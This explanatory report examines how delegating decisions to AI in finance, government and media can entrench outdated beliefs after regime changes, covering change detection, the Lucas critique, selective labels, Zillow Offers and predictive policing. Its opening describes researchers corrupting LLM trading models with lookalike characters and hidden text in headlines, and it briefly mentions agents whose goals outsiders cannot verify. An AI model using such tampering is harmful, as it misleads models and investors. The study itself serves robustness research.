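# Delegating the decisions of markets, bureaucracies and media feeds to AI systems: entrenchment, missed regime changes and safeguards

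## What is being handed to AI systems, and what is a regime change?

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make it or supply the recommendation that people normally follow. Investment firms, government agencies and media companies all do this to some extent, and deciding whether to buy a share is about the simplest case. Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov at the University of Liechtenstein designed ten trading models that scored how favourable financial headlines were and used the scores to forecast share prices. All ten made money over a 14-month test period ending in April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. The researchers then tampered with headlines by swapping letters for near-identical characters or embedding hidden text, changes a human reader would barely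 notice. The tampering worked on every model. In the worst case, doctored news about one company on one day cut a model's overall return by roughly 18 percentage points.

Each trading model was built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. LLMs are also the basis of chatbots and of many AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. Those examples stop at a date called the training cutoff. The model can still receive this morning's headline as an input, but its response depends on associations that came from older text.

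### Prices, forms and bits

A model receives a headline as a string of characters, so replacing one letter with a lookalike changes its input even though a person still reads the same headline. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that this kind of narrowing is much older than computers. He points out that a market reduces the world to prices, a bureaucracy to entries on forms, and a machine to bits. All three then find patterns in what remains and can use them without an explanation of why they hold. The reduction lets them handle far more cases than one mind could, but it also removes context. A loan form, for example, records an applicant's income but not the fact that the town's only factory closes next month.

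If nobody can explain a pattern, nobody can tell when it will stop holding. One of Danzig's examples is the barometer, whose reading falls before rain but doesn't cause it. In a pressurised aircraft cabin, the reading no longer indicates the weather outside. Expecting this requires an understanding of air pressure, which a record of past readings and rain doesn't provide.

Markets and bureaucracies miss different kinds of information. A bureaucracy deliberately considers only what is in the record, largely because it is meant to treat cases consistently. Market prices respond to weather, fashion and political news because many buyers and sellers look for information that might be profitable, as Friedrich Hayek argued. Danzig counts these human gatherers as an advantage that markets will keep over machines, at least for the foreseeable future. He also makes an exception for senior officials,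 who can add causal thinking to the rule-following below them. So an institution may lose little of its ability to notice change when software replaces a clerk who ticks boxes, but a lot when it replaces a trader who phones suppliers or a supervisor who reads complaints.

Danzig's point about narrow inputs does not depend on his claim that only humans have insight into causes, which is more contestable now than when he wrote, before ChatGPT came out. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes much the same comparison for LLMs and media feeds, and treats all of these systems as summaries that discard information. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for instance, standard grades let buyers trade grain without inspecting it, and the elevator owners who bought from farmers learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Statistical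 models lose information differently. Training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and the model may give no sign when it meets something genuinely new.

People disagree about whether handing decisions to AI differs in kind from handing them to a subordinate. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation". Yet he held, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), that neither delegation nor the risk of an agent with the wrong goals is new. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, takes the opposite view. An employee knows something that the employer does not, but the two could describe it in the same terms. An AI agent's decision rule may not translate into human concepts, a condition Brunnermeier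 calls asymmetric understanding, so outsiders cannot verify what the agent is pursuing. This matters for noticing change, because a manager can ask a trader what would make her drop her current view of the market, but a model's answer to the same question is useful only if it reflects what actually determines its trades.

### Advice, defaults and automatic decisions

Institutions delegate decisions to AI systems to different degrees. A system may give advice that a person weighs alongside other considerations, set a default that takes effect unless staff override it, or decide individual cases with no person involved.

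| Degree of delegation | Finance | Government | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A model summarises research for a fund manager | An AI agent compares a draft proposal with official strategy | A chatbot suggests headlines to an editor |
| Default that staff may override | A credit model refuses a loan unless a loan officer reverses the refusal | Software picks benefit claims for investigation unless a caseworker removes one | Software orders the stories on a front page unless an editor moves them |
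| Automatic decision | A program places a trade that nobody approves | Software calculates a debt and sends the demand without an official opening the file | A video app picks the next clip for each viewer |

In practice, the degrees of delegation blur. A loan officer with sixty files to clear before lunch may reverse almost none of the system's default decisions, which makes them effectively automatic even though the officer signs them. Advice can become automatic in the same way. The degrees differ in how often people depart from the system's output and on what grounds, and an organisation chart does not record either. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants at three meetings the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025 said the rise of AI agents challenged the idea that a person in the loop can remain the main check. Several wanted more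 weight on testing and monitoring the outcomes of whole systems.

### How far delegation has gone

Some of the better measurements of AI use come from British finance. On 26 October 2026 the sector's two main regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published a survey in which 86% of 196 responding firms said they used AI. The figure for 2024 was 75%, though The Legal 500 warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed in between. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned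 deployments.

The regulators' 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2%, but it measured something different from the 2026 figure, so the match does not show that nothing changed. In 2024, 2% of AI *use cases* involved fully autonomous decision-making, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported, while 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. The 2026 figure is a share of *firms* and covers only agents. Both figures describe formal authority and leave out how often staff overrule a recommendation. The real extent of delegation could be a good deal larger than 2% if it includes advice that people normally follow.

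JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. This seems to conflict with Danzig's statement that machines initiate about three-quarters of American stock trading. But most of that trading probably comes from older programs that execute strategies people chose, whereas the four firms are holding back from systems that would choose the strategies themselves.

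Other figures cover AI use in general, or expected use. Finastra, a company that sells software to banks, says all but 1% of UK financial firms use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*, but a firm can use AI for tasks such as meeting notes without delegating any decisions to it. In a 2025 survey by the Alternative Investment Management Association, 58% of fund managers expected to use AI more in investing. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that investors still used AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

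The American government publishes larger numbers that are harder to interpret. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that 56 federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Most were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases, according to FedScoop. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the growth since 2024 came from better reporting or new uses, she said it was "probably both and also NASA", which alone listed 425. Generative AI, which produces text or images, spread quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. But a transcription tool and a system that screens benefit claims would each add one to an inventory's total, so the total does not show how many decisions about people an AI system made or steered. A senior Pentagon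 official wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy, but it is unclear how many will.

Automated decisions are most routine in media. Software ranks a platform's posts by matching a compressed profile of the user with compressed descriptions of the available content, and no editor checks the result for each reader. The Reuters Institute's annual survey (2026) of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used source of news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the shares as 54% for those networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. Chatbots remain a small source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reported that weekly use for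 news rose from 7% to 10%, and to 17% among 18- to 24-year-olds, but only 1% of respondents call a chatbot their main source. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how much of the news an algorithm picked, or whether it changed anyone's mind.

### What counts as a regime change

A regime change, which economists also call a structural break, is a lasting change in the process that produces the data an institution relies on. For example, the Japanese government held the yen at 360 to the dollar from 1949 until 1971. A forecasting model fitted to data from the 1960s would have learned, correctly, that the rate hardly moved. In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by 1973 the major currencies floated against one another. The data from the 1960s were still an accurate record of an arrangement that no longer existed.

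The fall of a government can also make a whole administration's files out of date. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the following month Russia freed most prices. Even a planner's complete records of official prices and delivery targets then described rules that nobody enforced.

A snowstorm that empties the shops for a week is not a regime change, because the old process resumes afterwards. In the first days, though, a lasting change and a passing shock may look alike. A regime change can also happen slowly. The Reuters Institute describes the move from news sites to platforms as a gradual drift, and a publisher's forecasts will become a little less accurate each year if they assume that readers arrive through the front page.

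AI can itself cause a regime change. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) gives the example of an agency that invites public comments on its plans. Officials used to take a long, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its sender cared and knew the subject. Once most people let an LLM write the letter, fluent writing is no longer a sign of effort or knowledge, even if every letter comes from a real citizen. The agency can then misread the public even though it follows its procedures exactly.

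During such a change, people often keep relying on a narrative, a widely shared account of how the world works that guides decisions. One such narrative before 2008 was that American house prices do not fall everywhere at once. A narrative may be right for decades, and people are then slow to drop it because it has worked for so long. Entrenchment means that a belief or rule becomes harder to revise, whether or not it is still true.

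### The worry as a chain of four links

The case against delegation says that AI will make outdated narratives more entrenched. It rests on four statements, each open to its own test.

1. The system learns from the past. If a regime change comes after the training cutoff, or shortly before it, the training data hold little or no trace of it.
2. The system's decisions shape the new data. A bank that stops lending in a district gets no fresh repayment records from there. This is a feedback loop: outputs change the data from which the system, or its successor, later learns.
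3. Many institutions share the system's errors. Monoculture means that they rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors, so that no competitor stands out by being right.
4. Those who could correct the system lose their place or their influence. They might be analysts, caseworkers or local reporters, and what they supply is an independent signal, information whose errors do not depend on the system it serves to check.

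If any one of the four conditions fails, the damage is limited. If a model is out of date but its decisions do not affect the evidence, the next month's figures will reveal the error. If one bank is caught in its own feedback loop but its rivals are not, they will take its customers. The argument leads to lock-in, entrenchment so strong that contrary evidence no longer changes the shared belief, only when all four conditions hold at once.

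Developers retrain the largest LLMs infrequently because training is so expensive, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, while the models behind advertising and social media are cheap enough to update far more often. Outdated training data is therefore mostly a problem for LLMs. A feed that learns from yesterday's clicks has recent data, but that data records how users responded to what the feed showed them.

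The British survey offers a partial measure of the risk of shared errors. The three largest suppliers of models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin. Firms that depend on the same suppliers may still make different mistakes, since they may give the same model different data and ask it different questions. Correlated failures could also arise where the underlying models differ, as members of an industry group convened by the Bank of England thought, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In November 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

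A rival view starts from the record of the institutions that AI would be joining. In Maoist China, provincial statistics systematically overstated harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. False data, decisions based on them and officials in no position to object are all part of the worry about AI, and all were present in some form without computers. Before the 2008 crisis, investors relied on AAA ratings for bonds that did not deserve them, which Danzig cites as a case of mislabelled data. He doubts that people are less prone to error than machines, and notes that some catastrophes happened because humans rejected a correct machine judgment. Critics sometimes hold AI systems to a higher standard than rating agencies and planning ministries have met.

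On this view AI may also notice change sooner. It can go through more reports than any department could, and in some experiments AI models are less prone than people to herding, which means following others instead of using their own information. Jerry Bell, Victor Haghani and James White of Elm Partners, an investment firm, gave four popular AI models advance copies of Wall Street Journal front pages and had them bet on American shares and government bonds in a simulation. The Straits Times reported that Claude and ChatGPT matched the accuracy of elite traders in calling the direction of the market. That is some evidence that an LLM can draw sensible conclusions from the day's news, but it bears on regime change only if the front pages postdate the models' training cutoffs. Otherwise the models could have picked up the outcomes in training. All four models also took far too much risk. Their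 bets produced volatility of 20% to 40%, compared with a recommended range of roughly 7% to 15% for the investor in question. A trader who bets that much on each reading of the news can lose heavily on the few that are wrong.

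## Why would a system trained on the past miss a change?

A forecasting model can have a low average error on past data and still do badly just after a regime change, because the weeks after a change are a small part of the record. Suppose a supermarket chain tests two models on ten years of weekly sales that include one regime change. Model A is off by 2% in a normal week and by 20% in each of the four weeks after the change. Model B is off by 2.2% in a normal week and by 5% in each of those four weeks. Over all 520 weeks, the average error is 2.14% for Model A and 2.22% for Model B. The chain picks Model A for its lower average, even though its error is four times as large as Model B's in the weeks after the change, when the forecast matters most.

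Some error after a change is unavoidable, even for a model built to handle one. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule linking inputs to outputs switched partway through. The models had to work out the rule from the sequence, without retraining. Some versions got no hint about when the switch would come, while another got its exact position in advance. Error jumped at the switch in every version, even the one given the position, because none had yet seen examples of the new rule.

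Advance notice did help before the switch. The other versions had to hedge against a switch that might come at any moment, which made them less accurate while the old rule still held. So being ready for a change makes a model somewhat less accurate in normal times, and an institution that chooses models by average error will tend to reject the models that are ready.

### The Lucas critique

A model faces a further problem when the change comes from a new policy, because people alter their behaviour in response. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the practice of fitting equations to past data and then using them to work out what a different policy would do. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique. The equations had this general form:

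next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ (theta) stands for numbers economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists would normally hold θ fixed, put a new policy into the equation and read off the result. But θ summarises decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. Once they understand the policy has changed, they decide differently, and θ changes too.

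One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect the credit to end next year bring purchases forward, while firms that expect it to be permanent have no reason to hurry. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% a year and equipment that wears out at 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a credit firms know to be brief raises the amount of equipment they want about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and thought a more realistic delay would probably shrink the ratio. Even so, an equation that treats every credit as permanent could underestimate the effect of a temporary one several times over.

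Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the pattern in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In his version, a seller who sees the price of her product rise can't tell at first whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising, so she produces somewhat more. If inflation has averaged 2%, a year of 4% raises output. Data from such a period will show a stable trade-off, and a government might conclude that it can keep output higher by running 4% inflation every year. But sellers will come to expect 4%, and the extra output will disappear.

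Lucas called the equations' short-term forecasting success unquestioned, and explained it by the way forecasters worked. They refitted the equations often, ignored data from before 1947 and, after a run of errors in one direction, shifted the forecast to compensate. These habits let a model follow a changing economy from quarter to quarter, but they provide no evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, a machine-learning model that a bank retrains every month may predict next month's defaults very well and still be useless for predicting what borrowers will do if the bank changes its rules on late payment.

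The critique applies most clearly to changes that people understand in advance, and many regime changes, such as an epidemic, don't start with a policy. Keynesian economists also disputed that it explained why inflation and unemployment were both high in the 1970s. An LLM has one advantage over the equations Lucas had in mind, because its training text describes how people behaved under many policies in many countries. Lucas wanted economists to estimate how θ varies with the policy, and that text may contain some of the evidence they would need.

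### Speed against false alarms

A system that could adapt to a new regime must still tell the change apart from bad luck. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, use the example of a key that normally opens a chest four times out of five. In 5% of chests the lock has changed and the key never works. After k failures in a row, the probability that the lock has changed is

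0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

One failure raises the probability that the lock has changed from 5% to 21%, a second to 57% and a third to 87%. An agent that drops the key after one failure reacts quickly but gives up on one good key in five. If it waits for two failures, it gives up on one good key in 25, and if it waits for three, one in 125. Each extra failure it waits for reduces false alarms but adds a wasted attempt on every lock that has changed.

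The same trade-off applies to a stream of measurements such as weekly sales or loan defaults. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small pieces of evidence of a change until the total passes a set threshold. One common form works as follows.

1. Express each new observation as z, its distance from the old average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the observations normally scatter).
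2. Choose d, the size of shift to look for, also in standard deviations, and give the observation a score of d × z − d²/2. The score is positive if the observation fits the shifted average better than the old one.
3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

If d = 1, each score is z − 0.5. Observations of 0.2 and −0.5 have negative scores and leave the total at zero. If the next three are 1.3, 0.6 and 1.8, the total climbs to 0.8, 0.9 and then 2.2. One high reading adds little, but a run of moderately high ones soon adds up. Without the reset to zero, years of normal readings would build up a large negative total, which a real change would first have to cancel.

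The delay follows from the average score. While the old regime lasts, the average score is −d²/2, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After a shift of size d the average is +d²/2, and the total needs about h / (d²/2) observations to reach the threshold. A higher threshold also makes false alarms rarer. The average time between them grows roughly as eʰ, so h is roughly the natural logarithm of that time. Putting the two together gives a first approximation:

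delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / (d²/2)

For one false alarm per 1,000 observations the logarithm is 6.9, which gives the delays in the middle column.

| Size of shift, d | Delay from the formula | Delay with a finer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 observations | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 observations | 31 |
| 0.25 | 221 observations | 84 |

The formula tends to overestimate how long detection takes. With a threshold of 6.9, false alarms are rarer than one per 1,000, especially for small shifts, so a user who accepts exactly that rate can lower the threshold. The right-hand column adjusts for this with a correction by the statistician David Siegmund. In both columns, a small shift takes far longer to detect than a large one. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in a daily market series would go unnoticed for between four months and most of a year. In a series published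 once a quarter, even a shift of one standard deviation takes two and a half to three and a half years to detect, and economists can shorten that wait only by accepting more false alarms.

Reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay when the shift is large. Cutting the rate from one per 1,000 observations to one per 10,000 lengthens the formula's delay by a third, which is an increase from 14 to 18 observations for d = 1 but from 221 to 295 for d = 0.25.

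Every algorithm and every person faces this trade-off. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, when the patterns before and after the change are known, Page's test has the shortest possible worst-case average delay among methods that use the same observations and have the same rate of false alarms. A human analyst can still be faster if she has better information. To a first approximation, a second source that shifts by the same amount and has independent errors halves the delay. If she knows when a change is likely, she can also act on weaker evidence. Real detectors usually do worse than the formula predicts, because the old average has to be estimated and the size of the shift is unknown.

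### Evidence that does not reach the decision

When a system detects that its predictions are failing, it must choose whether to patch its model or replace it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tests whether language models can make this choice. The language model sees positions numbered from 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1. The ordinary rule is a threshold, so that every position from, say, 4 upwards has the label 1. 8% of the labels are flipped at random. In some series, the true rule is instead an interval, and the labels return to 0 above a certain position.

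Suppose position 15 comes up twice and has the wrong label both times. The cause could be noise, a quirk of position 15, a threshold that has moved, or an interval. In one history of this kind, the exact calculation gave the interval a probability of 71% and the quirk 21%. The model can record an exception for position 15, wait for more evidence, or accept a loss to start using interval rules as well. The last option is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to recover the loss. A bank faces a similar choice between adding another exception to its credit model and building a new model.

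The connection to regime change is indirect, because the rule in the interval series is an interval from the start and does not change partway through. The model has to detect that it has been using the wrong type of rule, as an institution must if its old kind of model cannot describe the new regime.

Li and colleagues tested 14 versions of three open model families, OLMo 3 Instruct, OLMo 3 Think and Tülu 3. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers compared predictions on pairs of series that fitted threshold rules equally well but differed in their evidence for an interval. With three anomalous positions, the language models' predictions shifted between the two series by only 0.09 to 0.43 of the shift in a Bayesian calculation, which updates probabilities exactly. That fraction stays above 0.80 even for a Bayesian calculation that starts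 out giving interval series a probability of just 0.5%. The models' predictions also changed at positions well below the anomalies, much as they would if the threshold had moved.

The models' decisions were worse than their predictions. When the models were given only the series, the price and the number of rounds left, their choice hardly varied with what the series contained. OLMo 3 Instruct's probability of paying for interval rules differed by at most one percentage point between the kinds of series. When paying was the right choice, the models' predictions had already moved towards the interval's labels 53% to 65% of the time, yet ten of the 13 versions tested on decisions never chose to pay. Listing the failed predictions in the prompt, and the positions where failures recurred, did not help.

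The researchers then stated in the prompt how much paying would gain per round. All 13 versions became more likely to pay as the gain rose, but 11 of them ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Written reasoning fixed this problem. Qwen 3 8B and two OLMo 3 Think models, which could reason at length before answering, weighed the gain against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the right proportions. But reasoning did not enable the models to work out the gain themselves. When they had only the series to go on, only Qwen 3 8B finished reasoning within the limit, and evidence of an interval raised its probability of paying by at most six percentage points.

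Small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on this task from scratch made nearly ideal decisions, so the language models' weakness probably comes from what they learned, not from their architecture. It is less clear how far the result extends to the models that banks and agencies use, which can be far larger. At 32 billion parameters, decisions based on the series alone still did not distinguish between the kinds of series, although the stated gain, price and remaining rounds had some influence even without written reasoning. The finding about reasoning comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might well do better.

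### Models that do adapt

In other experiments, models adapted to a switch quickly, but most of the switches were easy to see. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters a list of 1,000 random numbers that averaged 300, followed by numbers that averaged 700. The centre of the model's predictions soon moved to the new average, but their spread took about 300 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to settle. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model adjusted faster each time.

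The numbers had a standard deviation of 100, so the average shifted by four standard deviations. For a shift that large, the formula above gives a delay of less than one observation, and a person glancing down the list would spot the change. The model adapted much faster than what Sarfati and colleagues call an ideal observer, but that observer assumes the average never changes, so it keeps averaging old and new numbers together. A hundred numbers after the switch, the observer's estimate would still be only 336.

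The transformers in Dudley and colleagues' experiment came close to a more demanding benchmark, a Bayesian calculation that weights every possible position of the switch by the evidence. But every sequence they trained on contained exactly one switch, always between the 10th and 20th examples, so they had learned to expect one. An institution's records may cover decades without a comparable change.

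To measure how much this matters, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games built around the key and the chest, where the alternative to the key was another tool such as a hammer. After two failures, the models put 56% of their probability on the alternative, almost exactly the correct 57%. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. The share rose to 77%, so the models more strongly favored the option that was more likely.

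The result reversed when well-timed switches were rare in the training games. When the games showed the right switch in one of every 23 decisions made after two failures, nine of ten runs with small batches of attempts per problem learned to switch. At one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and RL removed a quarter to a half of the little probability the models had given to the alternative. They kept earning rewards with the key, which strengthened the habit of using it. With four to eight times as much RL training, though, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch at the one-in-232 level. If this carries over to larger systems, developers could help those systems respond better to regime changes by including many artificial ones in training.

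An agent can also adapt without changes to the underlying model. In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an LLM agent kept a written list of rules about its surroundings, tested each one and dropped those that later failed. In a simple grid world, one of three keys opened a door for 20 rounds, then a different key did, without warning. In the fairest version of the task, where the LLM alone solved about half of the rounds, the agent with tested rules solved 83% before the switch and 78% after it. In the two harder versions, its success rate rose after the switch, to 95% and 82%, while the LLM alone almost never succeeded. When the agent could not run experiments in these harder versions, its advantage disappeared.

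These figures come from only 60 rounds each. In the grid world, a wrong key fails every time. In a noisy setting the agent would need statistical tests before dropping a rule, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and it would then face the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. The agent could also lose almost nothing by trying a key and see the result at once, whereas a lender testing a new rule on real borrowers may wait years to learn whether they repay.

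There is also some evidence from real data. Dudley and colleagues gave an already trained forecasting model information about when changes occurred. Without retraining, its forecasts improved for infectious diseases and for financial volatility around the US central bank's interest-rate announcements. This only helps when the date of a possible change is known in advance.

### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars when its price forecasts failed in a changing market. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. Pricing software estimated what each home was worth, and staff took its condition into account. Zillow also had to predict prices three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. It aimed to keep its profit or loss on the homes within two percentage points of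 break-even.

The pandemic first froze the housing market and then caused a shortage of homes that pushed prices up at what the letter called an unprecedented rate. Some of Zillow's forecasts were too low and others too high. Low forecasts do little visible damage in a boom, because any home the company manages to buy sells for more than expected, but high forecasts leave it owning homes it can only sell at a loss.

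Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. At that pace, it would buy about 9,700 to 19,400 more homes in the three to six months its forecasts had to cover. Zillow could get some evidence earlier from other people's sales, but it saw the full results of its own pricing only after committing to thousands more purchases.

In mid-October Zillow stopped making new offers, citing a shortage of labour and capacity. About two weeks later it closed the business. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth, mostly on homes it had not finished buying. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, including the write-down. The company also planned to cut about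 a quarter of its staff. According to Fortune (2021), it still had 9,800 homes to sell and 8,200 more under contract, and expected to lose 5% to 7% on them overall.

People disagreed about the cause. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data firm Zonda, similarly said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". Former employees who spoke to the press put more of the blame on managers, who wanted to buy more homes and, by these accounts, pushed offers above the software's estimates. The labour shortage probably contributed too. Zillow reported that a lack of capacity had delayed sales, and the longer a home takes to sell, the further ahead its price has to be forecast.

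Zillow's announcement does not mention overrides, and the published totals do not show whether offers were too high because the software overestimated prices or because managers added to sound estimates. To separate the two, an investigator would need the software's estimate, the final offer and the resale price for each home. Both explanations could be true. Even if the software was at fault, managers chose to buy at that pace while relying on forecasts that had already underestimated prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that overpaying, not only the labour shortage, soon emerged as the problem. Zillow had to sell the homes it had bought, so its pricing errors appeared in its accounts within months.

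## How can a system's own decisions hide a change?

Zillow learned of its pricing errors when it sold the homes, but a lender that wrongly turns people away doesn't find out that they would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves only groups of applicants that it expects to repay at least 85% of loans. It expects one group to repay 80%, so it refuses everyone in that group. Then a large employer opens nearby, and the share who would repay rises to 92%. The lender's records don't show the change because nobody in the group has a loan to repay. Its estimate stays at 80% even if it retrains its model every month.

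### Missing outcomes

In the selective labels problem, a system's decisions determine which outcomes it sees. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses the example of a lender, which sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes. If an approved group's repayment rate falls from 90% to 78%, the lender sees the extra defaults and can stop lending to that group. But if a refused group's repayment rate rises, a lender that learns only from its own loans gets no new data on that group, so it rarely discovers that it was too pessimistic.

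A system's decisions can leave far more outcomes missing than recorded. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company rejected 337,277 (86%), and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. Of the 53,367 loans it issued, 8,644 ended in default. The application records also differ, because a rejected file shows the amount the applicant asked for, while a loan file may show a smaller amount set by the credit department.

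A lender can try to estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would behave like approved ones with similar details. For example, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) fits a model of default to the funded applicants in a set of CommBank loan applications. But this kind of estimate fails if the change affects only refused applicants and doesn't appear on the application form, as with the new employer.

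The more direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. If the lender approves 200 and the true rate is 92%, about 184 will repay. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.038

or about 4 percentage points. The plausible range is then 88% to 96%, which is clearly above the 85% cutoff. With only 50 loans the margin would be 7.5 points, and the lender couldn't quite rule out a rate below 85%.

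The cost of the test depends on how much the lender loses when a borrower defaults. Suppose each loan is for $1,000 and a defaulter repays nothing. If the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 85%, each repaid loan earns about $176. If the old belief was right, 40 of the 200 borrowers default and the lender loses about $11,800. If the repayment rate has risen to 92%, the lender earns about $16,500 on the test and an average of about $82 on every later loan to the group. A lender that expects another 1,000 applicants from the group should run the test if it thinks the chance of such a rise is above roughly 11%.

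This leaves out some drawbacks. The 40 people who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. The results arrive only as the loans come due, and a rise after the test will go unnoticed until the next one. But refusal can also hold people back. In the simulated lending market of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a refused applicant's credit score stays the same, while an approved applicant's can rise. An algorithm that accepted some riskier applicants reduced the separation between the accepted and rejected groups.

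A lender could also learn from disagreements among its loan officers. If applications are assigned to them roughly at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict one would have refused, and their repayment records help the lender judge the strict officer's refusals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods that use such differences. When a single model replaces the officers, the lender loses this evidence unless it deliberately adds some variation.

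The same gap exists in hiring, where a firm learns little about candidates it never interviews, and in benefit-fraud detection, where officials check only the claims that software selects. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a résumé screener designed to offer some interviews partly for what the firm will learn from them. The study used a firm's past records, which don't show how the candidates the firm passed over would have done.

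### Predictive policing

Police software can skew crime records, because officers record more crime in the places where it sends them. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum noted in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016).

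Lum and Isaac then fed the arrest records into an algorithm published by PredPol, an American company whose software forecasts where crime will happen. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the algorithm's forecast of further crime in the same place. Black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to have officers sent to their neighbourhoods. In a further simulation, officers recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As those records were fed back into the algorithm, the gap between its forecasts for targeted and other areas kept growing.

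*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically why this happens. Its simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B.

1. Fill an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back.
3. If the officer comes across a crime, add another ball of that colour.

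Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. If visits start equal, B gains 11 balls for every 10 A gains. B then gets slightly more visits, which widens its lead. In the long run, B gets all the patrols. If the two rates are identical, the final split depends on the starting balls and on early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

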